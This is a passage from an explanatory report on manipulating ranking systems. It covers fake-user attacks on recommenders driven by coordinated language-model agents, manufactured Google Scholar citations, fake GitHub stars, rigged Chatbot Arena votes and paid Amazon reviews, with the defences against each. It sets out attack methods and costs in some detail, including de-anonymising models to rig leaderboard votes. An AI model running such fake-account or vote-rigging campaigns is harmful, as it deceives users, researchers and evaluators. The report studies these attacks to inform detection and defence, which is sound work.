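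In some recommender systems, users' data stays on their own devices, which jointly train a shared model by sending it changes. Wang and colleagues explain that an attacker who controls some of these devices can send false changes directly, without having to influence the model through ratings.

### Attacks on graph-based recommenders

Many newer recommenders represent users and items as a network, with a link wherever a user has watched, bought or rated an item. Each user and item starts with a vector. The software repeatedly updates each vector by mixing in the vectors of linked users or items, so information travels from a user to a film, then to the film's other viewers, and then to other films they watched.

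A fake account adds links to this network. If it links to both an obscure target and a film that many real users watched, it creates a new path between the target and those users. In a simplified system that takes plain averages, five fakes added to a target with five honest viewers would supply half of the information the target receives in the first step, but only 0.25% for a film with 2,000 viewers. Items with few ratings therefore remain vulnerable in graph methods, and false information can now also spread beyond an account's immediate neighbours.

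In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) compared several attacks on LightGCN, a widely studied graph recommender, using data from the Chinese film site Douban. Without an attack, the target, an unpopular item, appeared in the top ten recommendations of 0.06% of test users. A random attack raised this to 0.19%. GSPAttack, which uses a substitute model to generate fake users and links, reached 0.48%. AgentSA, which uses language models, did best of these at 0.58%, nearly ten times the rate without an attack but still less than 1% of test users.

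### Language models as fake users

Optimised profiles may not make sense to a person, and profiles made only of ratings lack the written reviews that some sites and recommenders also use. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) introduced Agent4SR, which uses language models to simulate individual users. Each simulated user chooses items, rates them and writes reviews that fit its supposed tastes, and the system uses the reviews to spread features of the target item. The attacker doesn't need access to the recommender's internal data. Such reviews could also persuade shoppers directly.

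In Nguyen and colleagues' AGAS attack, one language model coordinates a group of fake accounts run by other language models. It changes the accounts' tasks during the campaign, based partly on the recommendations the site shows them. Nguyen and colleagues compared AGAS with earlier attacks on the MovieLens-100K dataset, with an unpopular film as the target and matrix factorisation as the recommender. All the attacks had the same budget of fake users.

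| Attack | How it makes profiles | Test users with the target in their top ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.18% |
| Random | Fixed recipe | 0.41% |
| Bandwagon | Fixed recipe | 0.62% |
| AUSH | Generator trained on real profiles | 1.06% |
| AgentSA | A separate language-model agent for each account | 1.27% |
| PoisonRec | Trial and error with rewards | 1.34% |
| AgentAttack | A language model choosing among ready-made profiles | 1.36% |
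| AGAS | Coordinated language-model agents | 4.00% |

AGAS needed no training and took about 24 minutes, while some of the older methods needed hours of preparation. It left the recommendations of other items close to normal, so an operator watching overall quality would have seen little change. It was also the strongest attack for unpopular targets on the other datasets. On Amazon reviews, it raised the target's share of users from 0.04% to 1.61% when the recommender used matrix factorisation.

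The threefold lead over the next-best attack probably overstates the value of coordination. In a separate comparison, Nguyen and colleagues ran all three language-model attacks with the same underlying models. With Claude Opus 4.5, AGAS reached 4.15%, AgentAttack 3.52% and AgentSA 3.44%. With Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model, the figures were 2.24%, 1.86% and 1.78%. Changing the language model made a bigger difference than changing the attack method, so better general-purpose models may strengthen these attacks even if the methods don't improve.

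### How well detectors did in 2026

Nguyen and colleagues also tested five detectors. The table gives F1 scores on MovieLens-100K for three of them. A perfect score is 1, as in the tests for review rings.

| Detector | What it examines | PoisonRec | AgentSA | AgentAttack | AGAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaseDetect | Statistics of each profile | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| PCASelectUsers | Principal components | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
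| GAGE | Groups of related accounts | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.33 |

Profiles written by language models were not always hard to detect. The detector GAGE did better against AgentSA than against the older PoisonRec attack, because AgentSA's agents followed similar prompts and left similar histories. All five detectors did much worse against AGAS.

However, other figures from the same test suggest that differences in the test conditions may account for part of that drop. Against AGAS, PCASelectUsers caught 29.5% of the fakes, 37.5% of the profiles it flagged were fake, and it classified 35.5% of all profiles correctly. Together, these percentages imply that more than half the test profiles were fake and that the detector wrongly flagged well over half of the honest ones. Against PoisonRec, the same calculation implies that about 30% of the profiles were fake and that the detector wrongly flagged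 only about 2% of the honest ones. Good camouflage would explain why the detector missed more of the AGAS fakes, but not why it flagged so many more honest users.

Even the good scores would not carry over to a site where fakes are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 accounts are fake, and PCASelectUsers performs as it did against PoisonRec. It would catch 79 of the fakes but also flag about 200 honest users, so roughly seven in ten flagged accounts would be honest. In the test, where fakes were far more common, only about one in twenty flagged accounts was honest.

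*SemanticShield* uses a language model to detect fake profiles. After an initial screening, the model checks whether the items in each suspicious user's history make sense together, using information about the items that purely numerical detectors ignore. This could expose an account that rated a random mixture of films. However, agents such as those in Agent4SR are designed to produce histories whose items do make sense together.

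Operators can also limit the damage without identifying every fake. Wang and colleagues describe training methods that give less weight to doubtful data or add information from text and images. A later section covers rules that provably limit a group's influence. No single defence suits every attack, and Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Attacks and Detections in Recommender Systems* that researchers have not yet systematically matched defences to the characteristics of attacks.

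### From public datasets to working systems

Nearly all of these results come from offline tests. Researchers take a public dataset, add fake profiles, train a recommender and count how often it recommends the target. Williams and colleagues used MovieLens-100K about twenty years ago, and Nguyen and colleagues still used it in 2026, along with data from the Netflix Prize, a contest launched in 2006. Familiar datasets make it easier to compare methods, and *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) offers a software library, ShillingREC, for testing attacks under the same conditions. But a small set of film ratings may be a poor model of a modern shop or video service.

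These tests usually let false data into the training set unfiltered. A working service can reject an account before its ratings count, or delete it later. It may also use clicks, viewing time, purchases and account age, some of which are expensive to fake. For example, if a shop learned only from completed purchases, 100 fake customers who each bought 20 items at $10 would cost $20,000 before any refunds. Clicks are much cheaper to fake, so additional data helps only if the system gives more weight to data that is more expensive to fake. AGAS was designed to react to signs of suppression, but Nguyen and colleagues ran it in an offline simulation, not against a company's fraud team.

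The number of accounts needed may also look small only because the test dataset is small. An attack with 1% as many fakes as real users needs about ten accounts on MovieLens-100K but 100,000 on a service with ten million users. Confirming those 100,000 accounts by telephone, at the American price of $0.26 each, would cost $26,000 before anyone built a profile. An attacker promoting an obscure item to a narrow audience might need far fewer accounts, because the fakes only have to outweigh the honest users who affect that item's recommendations.

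Evidence from working systems is harder to interpret. Lam and Riedl began their study partly because a long-standing MovieLens user was convinced that people were promoting new films with false ratings. They searched hard for signs of this and found none. However, subtle attacks might have escaped the search, and film companies had less to gain from manipulating MovieLens, a research site, than a large shop. Lam and Riedl also noted that Amazon had found abuse of its recommendation features at least twice, and that some eBay users bought good ratings from one another. These incidents show that people were willing to manipulate commercial systems, but not that they used the profile attacks tested in the experiments. Companies know more about attacks on their own services, but they rarely publish the data because it could help attackers, according to Data Skeptic's *Shilling Attacks on Recommender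 Systems*.

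## Manufactured citations

An attacker promotes an item in a recommender system by adding accounts, and a scientist in a citation index by adding documents. Each document can contain dozens of references, which count even if nobody reads the document.

Manufactured citations can help an academic get a job or a promotion. For *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues emailed more than 30,000 academics at ten leading universities to ask how they judge candidates. Most of the 574 who replied consider citation counts, and over 60% of those get the counts mainly from Google Scholar, a free search engine that indexes academic documents from across the web. The response rate was below 2%, so the exact shares are doubtful, but Google Scholar was more popular than all the other databases combined.

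### How references become rankings

The simplest measure is an author's total number of citations. The *h-index* is the largest number h such that h of the author's papers have at least h citations each. Papers with 10, 8, 5, 4 and 1 citations give an h-index of 4. One highly cited paper cannot raise the h-index much, but in this example five extra citations, one for the fourth paper and four for the fifth, would raise it to 5.

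Journals have an *impact factor*, which comes from Clarivate, the company that owns the Web of Science index. Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) defines it as

2025 impact factor = (citations in 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023 and 2024) / (articles and reviews it published in those two years)

A journal with 80 articles and 120 citations has an impact factor of 1.5. One new paper with 40 references to those articles would raise it to 2.0.

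These measures treat a reference in an obscure paper like one in a celebrated paper. PageRank, which Google developed for web pages, weights each citation by the rank of its source. For a paper p in an index of N papers,

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d · Σ PR(q)/L(q)

where the sum runs over the papers q that cite p, and L(q) is the number of references in q. The damping factor d is usually 0.85. One can picture a reader who follows a random reference 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random paper. The score is the share of time the reader spends on p.

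An uncited paper has only the first term, 0.15/N. Suppose an attacker adds ten new papers whose only reference is to that paper. Each has a score of 0.15/N and passes on 85% of it, so the target's score becomes

0.15/N + 10 × 0.85 × 0.15/N = 1.425/N

or about 1.43/N. (The ten additions also increase N, but in a large index this hardly matters.) The scores of all papers add up to at most 1, so the average is at most 1/N, and ten papers that nobody has cited have lifted the target above it. If the target also cited those ten papers and nothing else, the score would circulate between them and the target would reach 5.1/N. A published paper cannot normally cite later ones, but authors can revise a preprint.

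PageRank makes bulk forgery less efficient than it is under a raw citation count. In a raw count, every extra reference adds a full citation, but under PageRank an uncited paper can pass on only 0.1275/N in total, however many references it lists. A paper with a score of 20/N and 40 references passes on 0.425/N through each reference, which is more than the combined contribution of three uncited fake papers that cite only the target.

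### Experiments on Google Scholar

In April 2012 a Spanish research group tested whether Google Scholar would count citations from obviously fake documents (Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas, 2012, *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics*). In less than half a day, the researchers pasted together some text, ran it through Google Translate and divided it into six documents by an invented author. Each document cited the same 129 papers by members of the group, for a total of 774 citations. Google Scholar indexed the documents 25 days after the researchers put them on a university web page.

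| Researcher | Citations before and after | h-index before and after | Papers with at least 10 citations, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delgado López-Cózar | 862 → 1,297 | 15 → 17 | 20 → 40 |
| Torres-Salinas | 227 → 409 | 9 → 11 | 7 → 17 |
| Robinson-García | 4 → 29 | 1 → 4 | 0 → 0 |

The h-index was harder to raise than the other measures, especially for established researchers. Six extra citations per paper can raise an h-index by at most six, because any paper that ends up with h citations must have had at least h − 6 already. Delgado López-Cózar and colleagues calculated that one journal's h-index would rise from 12 to 19, and its rank among Spanish-language journals from 20th to 5th. But the limit of six means the new h-index could not exceed 18, so the predicted rank may also be too high.

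About a decade later, Ibrahim and colleagues invented an author at an invented university and had ChatGPT write 20 articles that cited only this author's work. They submitted the articles to four preprint servers, which post papers before peer review, and three accepted them. The fourth, arXiv, asks new users for an address at a credible research institution or an endorsement from another scientist. The author's Google Scholar profile reached 380 citations and an h-index of 19, as expected if each of the 20 papers cites the other 19. Google Scholar also counted citations to papers that existed only as entries in the reference lists.

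The researchers then bought 50 more citations for the same author from a company whose papers had cited a suspicious profile. The citations came from five papers. Four of these were about the politics of fake news but appeared consecutively in a special issue of a journal that mainly publishes chemistry. Two of the five papers mentioned none of their listed references in the text. One other author received the same 18 citations from all five, which suggests the company was filling several orders at once.

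Such services can be cheap. *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation* (Richardson, 2025) reproduces an advertisement offering 100 citations for $300. The advertisement linked to the profile of an apparent client, whose citations had risen from 135 in 2023 to 1,223 in 2024.

These experiments show that manipulation is possible, but not how common it is. Ibrahim and colleagues collected about 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles by following links between co-authors, starting from two members of their own team, so the profiles were not a random sample. They searched for authors whose citations had jumped at least tenfold in a year, picked out 114 with highly irregular records, and compared five of these with similar authors. In their peak years, 96% of the five authors' citations were missing from Scopus, a more selective database, compared with 43% for the similar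 authors. One author received 2,025 citations in one year from 45 papers, each of which cited 45 of the author's works.

### Self-citation, cartels, stacking and mills

Buying citations is the newest of several practices that can inflate a count.

| Practice | Where the citations come from | Who gains | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-citation | An author's or journal's own papers | The same author or journal | New work builds on earlier work |
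| Citation cartel | Authors or editors who agree to cite one another | All the members | Specialists read each other's work |
| Citation stacking | A "donor" journal that cites a "recipient" unusually often | The recipient journal | Both journals serve the same small field |
| Citation mill | Papers produced in order to cite particular authors | Paying or favoured authors | The author may not know about it |

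Stacking is a pattern in the numbers and does not by itself establish the agreement that a cartel requires. The Scholarly Kitchen (2018), a blog about academic publishing, noted that people informally call the pattern a "citation cartel". But in a comment on an earlier post on the blog, a representative of Thomson Reuters, which then owned the index, refused to use the term because intent or collusion cannot be inferred from the data.

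Outsiders often face the same difficulty with individual researchers. *Uncovering a "citation ring"* (Fisch, 2026) recounts allegations against a computer scientist with more than 1,000 co-authors and, by 2025, more than 23,000 citations. María de los Ángeles Oviedo-García, who also investigated the review mills described earlier, found that the scientist and his co-authors had passed review assignments to one another and pressed authors to cite their work. He categorically denies any coordination, pressure or exchange of citations.

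Paper mills may also use new papers to cite their old ones. Xu Yue (2026) reported in China Science Daily that Adrian Barnett and colleagues used a language model to search 33,159 papers in 20 high-impact cancer journals for text resembling retracted paper-mill articles. The model flagged 4,085 papers, or 12.3%, and these tended to cite one another. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) reported that the flagged papers received 50% to 100% more citations than other papers in the first one to three years but had fewer readers. The researchers estimated that suspect papers may have raised one journal's two-year citation rate by 10% to 21% a year.

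The model sometimes flags honest papers. Barnett replied to this objection that the sample was large enough for the overall trend to hold, but a larger sample does not reduce bias. If the model tended to flag honest papers on fashionable subjects, those papers would also cite one another and collect many citations. The flagged papers' low readership counts against this explanation, since fashionable papers should also attract more readers.

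### Fake preprints and a denial

A 2026 case shows why a suspicious record does not identify the culprit. Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, was checking Google Scholar when she found a reworded copy of a preprint she had written with Grischa Liebel and Sebastian Baltes. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* reports that none of the copy's six listed authors existed, although three were listed with the real authors' affiliations. Many of the copy's references were unrelated to its subject.

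The reference list cited one researcher at a Chinese university especially often. Liebel looked up one of this researcher's most cited works, a 2025 conference paper, and found that 87 of its 91 citations came from preprint servers. Fifteen fake papers on the server SSRN cited it. Google Scholar also listed arXiv papers as citing it, but Liebel opened them and found no reference to it.

The researcher denied any part in the scheme and told Retraction Watch that he had reported the papers himself. He had earlier written that he noticed the abnormal citations in November 2025, closed his profile and suspected an impersonator. A second researcher, cited heavily in the first fake paper, also denied involvement and asked SSRN to remove the paper.

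The citations show who gained but not who arranged them, so outsiders cannot use them to check either denial. A mill might cite other authors alongside its clients, and Liebel pointed out that somebody could use fake citations to discredit a colleague. The 2012 experiment also benefited innocent researchers. Its six documents cited papers by the group's co-authors, many of whom noticed the strange citations and asked about them. Payment records, or details of the accounts that uploaded the papers, would be much better evidence, but outsiders rarely have access to either.

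### Concentration and shared reference lists

Citation mills can leave traces because it is easier to put many references to a client in one paper than to write many papers. To measure this, Ibrahim and colleagues propose the *citation concentration index*, or c²-index, which is the largest number n such that n papers each cite the author at least n times. They then multiply it by the share of the author's citations that come from those papers. For example, if an author has a c²-index of 40 and those 40 papers supply 10% of the author's citations, the adjusted index is 40 × 0.10 = 4.

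The adjustment matters because other papers often cite several of a leading scientist's works together. Some Nobel laureates had a c²-index above 40, but none had an adjusted index above 2. In a database of more than 200 million papers, 14,441 scientists scored at least 2 and 485 at least 5. Four scientists already involved in public scandals all scored above 5. The researchers chose them for that reason, so the result does not show how many high scorers are honest.

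The index can also miss purchased citations. Suppose an author has 100 ordinary citations, each from a different paper, and buys 50 more, ten from each of five papers. The c²-index would be 5, but only a third of the author's citations would come in bulk, so the adjusted index would be only 1.7.

A second method compares the citing papers with one another. In the journal that published four of the five papers with purchased citations, Ibrahim and colleagues linked every pair of papers that shared a reference and looked for groups with unusually many references in common. In one group, eight papers all cited the same 33 works by one author. Richardson found a similar pattern in two fake journals, where about 3,000 references appeared in more than one document, and estimated that the operation had served dozens of clients, if not hundreds. This method can expose several clients at once, but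 Ibrahim and colleagues stress that it cannot prove that anyone paid for a citation.

Advertisements provide evidence from outside the citation network. In *Opening Pandora's box*, Pirelli (2026) collected offers for more than 4,000 paper titles or topics from social media and matched them to 2,062 papers in the proceedings of 366 conferences. Citation manipulation was among the irregularities in the matched papers. An offer of sale is stronger evidence against a paper than an odd reference list, but it does not show which of the cited authors paid.

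### What index owners and preprint servers have done

Clarivate withholds a journal's impact factor for a year if its citation pattern is far outside the norm for its subject. For self-citation, it compares the journal's rank with and without citations to itself. For stacking, it examines how much of the recipient journal's impact factor comes from the donor journal, and whether the donor's citations fall mostly in the two years that count toward the impact factor. Publishers can appeal, but only with data. Clarivate does not accuse the journals of wrongdoing, and they stay in its index.

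In 2025 Clarivate withheld 20 impact factors, 16 for self-citation and four for stacking. According to its *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025), self-citations made up 49% to 92% of the citations counted in the 16 journals' impact factors. One of these journals was Clinical Hemorheology and Microcirculation, where the loss of the impact factor led to the inquiry and the 45 retractions described earlier. In one of the two stacking cases, the donor journal supplied 31% of the citations counted in the recipient's impact factor, and 83% of the donor's citations to the recipient were to papers from the two years that the impact factor covers. Both donors also lost their impact factors.

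The reports covered 22,249 journals that year, according to Clarivate (2025), so fewer than one in a thousand lost its impact factor. The number of journals that lose their impact factor each year does not measure how common manipulation is. It fell from 33 in 2020 to three in 2022 and rose to 17 in 2024, when Clarivate's reports added another 7,200 journals, according to Retraction Watch (2024). Since 2025 Clarivate has also left out citations to and from retracted papers. This change affected 1% of journals in its first year, according to Retraction Watch (2025), but it does not remove citations to and from fake papers that nobody has retracted.

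Google has acted less consistently. The fake citations from the 2012 experiment remained after the documents were gone. One of the experimenters wrote in a comment on The Scholarly Kitchen that Google temporarily removed most of the affected profiles two days after the group posted its paper, then restored them without the fake citations. The last traces disappeared in August, and Google never contacted the group. More recently, Richardson and others made a cat highly cited as a demonstration, and Google removed the cat's citations in less than a week. A year later, Google had still not removed citations from papers that they had shown to be part of a paid scheme.

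Preprint servers can remove the fake papers, but their citations may still be counted. SSRN took down all 15 papers in the O'Brien case, the last four after questions from journalists. PhilPapers, an index of philosophy papers, deleted everything from the two fake journals within days of Richardson's report. But when the server Authorea deleted its copies of the 20 ChatGPT articles after two weeks, Google Scholar kept counting their references. Nearly a third of the articles that cited the five suspicious authors had also disappeared from their original sites. A hiring committee, or an AI referee that uses citations as evidence, may therefore see a citation count whose sources it can no longer inspect.

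### False positives in small fields

In a small field, honest researchers have few people to cite. Suppose each research group splits its citations to other groups equally among those in its field. With 201 groups, each receives 0.5% of those citations from any other group, but with six groups, each receives 20%. A rule that flagged every pair of groups exchanging more than 10% would flag everyone in the smaller field.

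Clarivate tries to avoid this by comparing journals within subject categories. It also exempts new journals from its penalty for stacking, because citations to them naturally fall in recent years. But its categories can be broad. Four of the 16 journals penalised for self-citation in 2025 belonged to a single mathematics category. A specialised journal might differ from the rest of such a category simply because its specialty has few other journals.

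Databases can also attribute a citation to the wrong source. In *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale*, Florath (2026) used software to search the reference files of 167,727 arXiv submissions for journals suspected of publishing almost anything for a fee. Of the references the software first labelled clearly predatory, 19.6% were labelled using evidence about an unrelated journal or other venue, because the software had matched them by name alone.

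Investigators can reduce such errors by checking how the citing paper uses its references. Specialists who cite one another normally discuss the work they cite. Ibrahim and colleagues examined 50 papers that cited five suspicious authors, and in 18 of them every reference to the suspicious author appeared only in the bibliography. The size of a field can't easily explain this pattern, but a mill could easily avoid it by having a language model write a plausible sentence around each reference.

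## Bought votes, stars and product reviews

A fake citation has to appear in a document, but on many websites users can show support with one click. Researchers have closely studied three systems that count such support: the stars programmers give to software, the votes that rank AI models, and the reviews shoppers leave on Amazon.

### Fake stars on GitHub

GitHub is the main site where programmers publish open-source software, in project folders called repositories. Users can star a repository to bookmark it or show approval, and many programmers consider the star count when choosing software. Some investors also consider it when judging a start-up, which gives founders a reason to buy stars. Criminals buy them to make malware look trustworthy. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2026) describes a repository that posed as a blockchain application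 and stole cryptocurrency. It had 111 stars, of which at least 109 were probably fake.

The researchers wrote a program called StarScout and ran it on the public record of 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024. They reasoned that a seller who promises stars by a deadline must either use throwaway accounts or make the same accounts act together repeatedly, so StarScout looks for signs of both.

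An account matches the *low-activity signature* if it starred one repository, did at most one other thing there on the same day, and did nothing else on GitHub. One such account is weak evidence of a fake star, because real users also sign up, star something and lose interest. StarScout therefore counts these accounts only when a repository has at least 50 suspected fake stars, since sellers usually offer batches of 50 or more.

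The *lockstep signature* is a group of at least 50 accounts and at least 10 repositories in which each repository received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. The 25 accounts can differ between repositories. No known method can quickly find all the largest such groups in a network this big, so StarScout uses CopyCatch, an algorithm that Facebook deployed against fake likes. CopyCatch starts from one repository and repeatedly adjusts the time window and the list of accounts to make the group as large as possible. This works well in practice but can miss groups.

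Some flagged accounts had also starred famous projects, probably as cover. To avoid blaming those projects, the researchers kept a repository only if more than 10% of all its stars were fake and if, in at least one month, it had received more than 50 fake stars that made up over half of that month's total. StarScout flagged 6.0 million stars, 4.93 million of them for lockstep behaviour. The 18,617 remaining repositories had received 3.81 million of the flagged stars, which is probably closer to the number that people ordered for their own projects.

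He and colleagues tested StarScout on a malware network that other investigators had already exposed, because buying stars for the test would have funded the sellers. StarScout found 81% of the network's 847 repositories and 76% of its 15,672 accounts. To check for false alarms, the researchers counted how many of the flagged repositories no longer existed in January 2025. About 90% were gone, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with 50 or more stars. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 4%. Deletion is indirect evidence, because GitHub removes malware and pirated software whether or not their stars are fake. The researchers also point out that a program that was right 99% of the time would still have wrongly flagged about 180 repositories.

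Fake star campaigns grew quickly in 2024. In July, 3,499 repositories with such campaigns made up 16.66% of all repositories that received at least 50 stars that month. Over the whole period, campaign stars were about 1.2% of all stars. The July share is much higher partly because a repository needs only 50 stars to be counted, and 50 is a typical minimum order.

About 84% of these repositories were active for less than ten days, and the names of the deleted ones suggest malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats and cryptocurrency bots. Only 78 appeared on GitHub's list of trending projects, according to an archive that covers five programming languages. In a sample of the repositories still online, spam and malware were the largest category (23%), followed by AI projects (17%).

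To find out whether fake stars attract real ones, the researchers compared each repository's monthly counts with its later growth.

| A 1% increase in | Real stars the next month | The month after | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real stars | +0.36% | +0.15% | +0.10% |
| Fake stars | +0.07% | +0.03% | −0.04% |

Fake stars thus had about a fifth of the apparent effect of real ones at first, and the promotion lasted less than two months. These are associations, and buying stars may not have caused them. An inexperienced developer, for example, might both buy stars and fail to make software that people want. The later decline also would not deter a criminal whose repository only needs to survive for a few days. A later section covers whether visible popularity changes people's choices.

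### How votes become a rating

A leaderboard that compares AI models has to combine thousands of separate contests into one ranking, rather than just count stars. The best-known, Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. Only votes cast before the reveal affect the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

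Arena calculates its ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings, R:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The numbers 10 and 400 set the scale, which comes from the Elo ratings used in chess. The software looks for the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most likely. If there are only two models and no ties, the answer is the gap at which the predicted win rate equals the actual one:

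R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(A's wins / B's wins)

Suppose models A and B have each won 500 of their 1,000 contests against each other. The ratio of their wins is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the models have equal ratings. If an attacker adds 100 votes for A, the record becomes 600 to 500 and A's rating is 400 × log₁₀(1.2), or about 32 points, higher than B's. A's predicted win rate rises from 50% to 54.5%.

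A gain of 32 points would have moved a model from joint 18th place to second on Arena in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the top model had 1527 points that week and the one in joint 18th place had 1490.

The example fits a newcomer, since Arena lists models once they have at least 1,000 votes, although most have more by then. Changing an established model's score takes more votes. In early September the leading model had 27,189 votes, according to an earlier edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). A model that had won half of that many contests against equal opponents would need about 2,700 extra wins to gain 32 points, but only about 160 to gain two. In November two points separated seventh place from tenth. This gap is smaller than the margin of error, so a careful reader would treat the models as tied, but a company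 can still advertise the higher place.

### Recognising an unnamed model

An attacker who wants to vote for one model first has to recognise its answers. Huang and colleagues (2025) showed that this is easy in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. They collected 50 answers from each of 22 models to every test prompt, then trained a simple classifier to tell one model's answers from the rest. Using only word counts, the classifier was right more than 95% of the time for most models when the prompts were well chosen. Asking models to identify themselves also worked, but Arena already discarded votes when an answer revealed a model's name.

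The researchers then replayed about 1.7 million real Arena votes offline and added rigged ones, assuming that the attacker recognised the target model 95% of the time and voted only when it seemed to be present. Because Arena chooses which models answer, the attacker also had to submit many prompts without voting on the answers.

| Change in the target's rank | Votes it already had | Rigged votes needed | Prompts needed |
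|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 1st | 77,509 | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

About a thousand votes could therefore change the order at the top. An attacker would have to submit many more prompts than that, because any one of the 129 models appears in only about 1.6% of random pairings. A new model would require fewer prompts, since Arena shows new models more often. At the time of the study, Arena knew of no attempts to rig its rankings, so these figures describe only what an attacker could do.

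### Why votes in other models' contests matter

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to raise a target model's ranking by voting in contests between other models. Bradley–Terry ratings depend on one another, because beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one. A vote between two other models therefore changes their ratings and those of every model connected to them through past contests.

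Suppose the target model, T, has 500 wins and 500 losses against model C, and C has the same record against model B. T and B have never met, and all three have the same rating. If an attacker adds 100 votes for C over B, C moves 32 points ahead of B. T's record against C has not changed, so T stays level with C and also moves 32 points ahead of B. The attacker has moved T past B without voting in any of T's contests. On the real leaderboard, where models have many opponents, each vote has a weaker effect, but the attacker can use nearly every vote.

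Min and colleagues simulated vote rigging on about 1.7 million historical votes for 129 models. In one run, Phi-3-small-8k-Instruct rose 15 places, compared with one place when about 27,000 ordinary votes were added without rigging. Across several target models, 20,000 rigged votes raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only in the target's own contests. The method still raised the target five or six places when it did not appear in any of the new contests. Adding 100,000 votes from other users reduced the gain by only about one place.

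The averages assume that the attacker knows which two models are competing. They also concern models that started around 92nd place, so a ten-place rise there is weak evidence of what the attack could do in the top ten. In a more realistic test with 25 models, a trained classifier had to identify which model wrote each answer. The attack raised the target model by an average of about five places when the attacker had the full voting record and three when they had only the public ratings.

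### Defences and the leaderboard in 2026

Huang and colleagues divide the cost of an attack into three parts:

cost = accounts × price per account + prompts × cost per prompt + cost of the classifier

The classifier would cost an estimated $440. If one account could submit unlimited prompts, that would be nearly the whole cost. If the site instead allowed 100 prompts per account, moving the second-placed model to first would take 450 accounts, which would cost $117 at the American price for phone verification given earlier. Logins and vote limits are therefore a weak barrier on their own, unless accounts are expensive.

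Rejecting repeated prompts looks much stronger if the attacker has to train a new classifier for each prompt. The researchers estimated that this would cost about $2.20 per prompt, or $99,000 for 45,000 prompts. But Min and colleagues' classifier also worked on prompts it had not seen in training. In a test with three models on the real site, it correctly identified between 22 and 30 out of 30 answers to new prompts, depending on the model and the type of question. An attacker with such a classifier could avoid most of the cost.

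The site can also look for users with unusual preferences. Huang and colleagues tested whether a user's choices would be very unlikely for an ordinary visitor. The test exposed attackers who voted at random whenever the target was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking in those contests. Publishing slightly altered ratings would expose the second group too, but would give honest readers a less accurate leaderboard.

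Another possible defence is to discard votes for models that were strongly expected to lose. When Min and colleagues discarded every vote for a model with less than a 30% chance of winning, the attack still gained six or seven places. The rule can also distort the results of honest voting. If one model wins 70% of its contests against another, three in ten honest votes go to the weaker model, and removing such votes would exaggerate the difference between the two.

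Arena worked with Huang and colleagues on its defences. It already used bot protection, rate limits on voting and checks for malicious users, and in January 2025 it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test that screens out automated visitors. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an older document from when the site had that name, listed Sybil attacks as a concern and planned further statistical checks. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, explains how the site chooses and scores models but does not list its safeguards against rigged votes. The FAQ invites visitors to vote as often as they like. Secrecy about safeguards may hinder attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how well the site would resist an attack today.

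A high rank has become more valuable. In June, Constantin reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) that visitors had submitted more than 10 million comparisons and that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍* (2026).

Rankings can also be unfair without rigged votes. The Decoder reported on a 2025 study which argued that opaque procedures gave large developers an advantage. LMArena disputed this conclusion. Under the 2026 policy, developers may still privately test several unreleased versions of a model before choosing one to publish.

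### Paid reviews on Amazon

Evidence of actual buying is much better for product reviews. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, studied private Facebook groups in which Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. On an average day in 2020 they found about 23 groups, with around 16,000 members each, although many people probably belonged to more than one. Reviewers bought the product, posted a five-star review and got their money back from the seller. For about 15% of the products, sellers also offered an extra payment, averaging $6.24.

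These reviewers are real people who bought the products, so Amazon marks their reviews as verified. An identity check would not stop them, just as it would not stop real professors who collude.

Research assistants identified about 1,500 products whose sellers recruited reviewers between October 2019 and June 2020. Few were new or badly rated. When the researchers first saw them in the recruitment groups, the typical product was about five months old and had 45 reviews, and the average rating was 4.4 stars, slightly above that of competing products.

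The researchers also worked out when a fake review pays for itself. Let P be the price, λ the share of the price left after production costs, c Amazon's commission, τ the sales tax rate and F the payment fee. A review with no extra payment costs the seller P(1 − λ + τ + F + c), and each extra sale to an ordinary customer earns P(λ − c). The seller breaks even when the review brings in

Q = (1 − λ + τ + F + c) / (λ − c)

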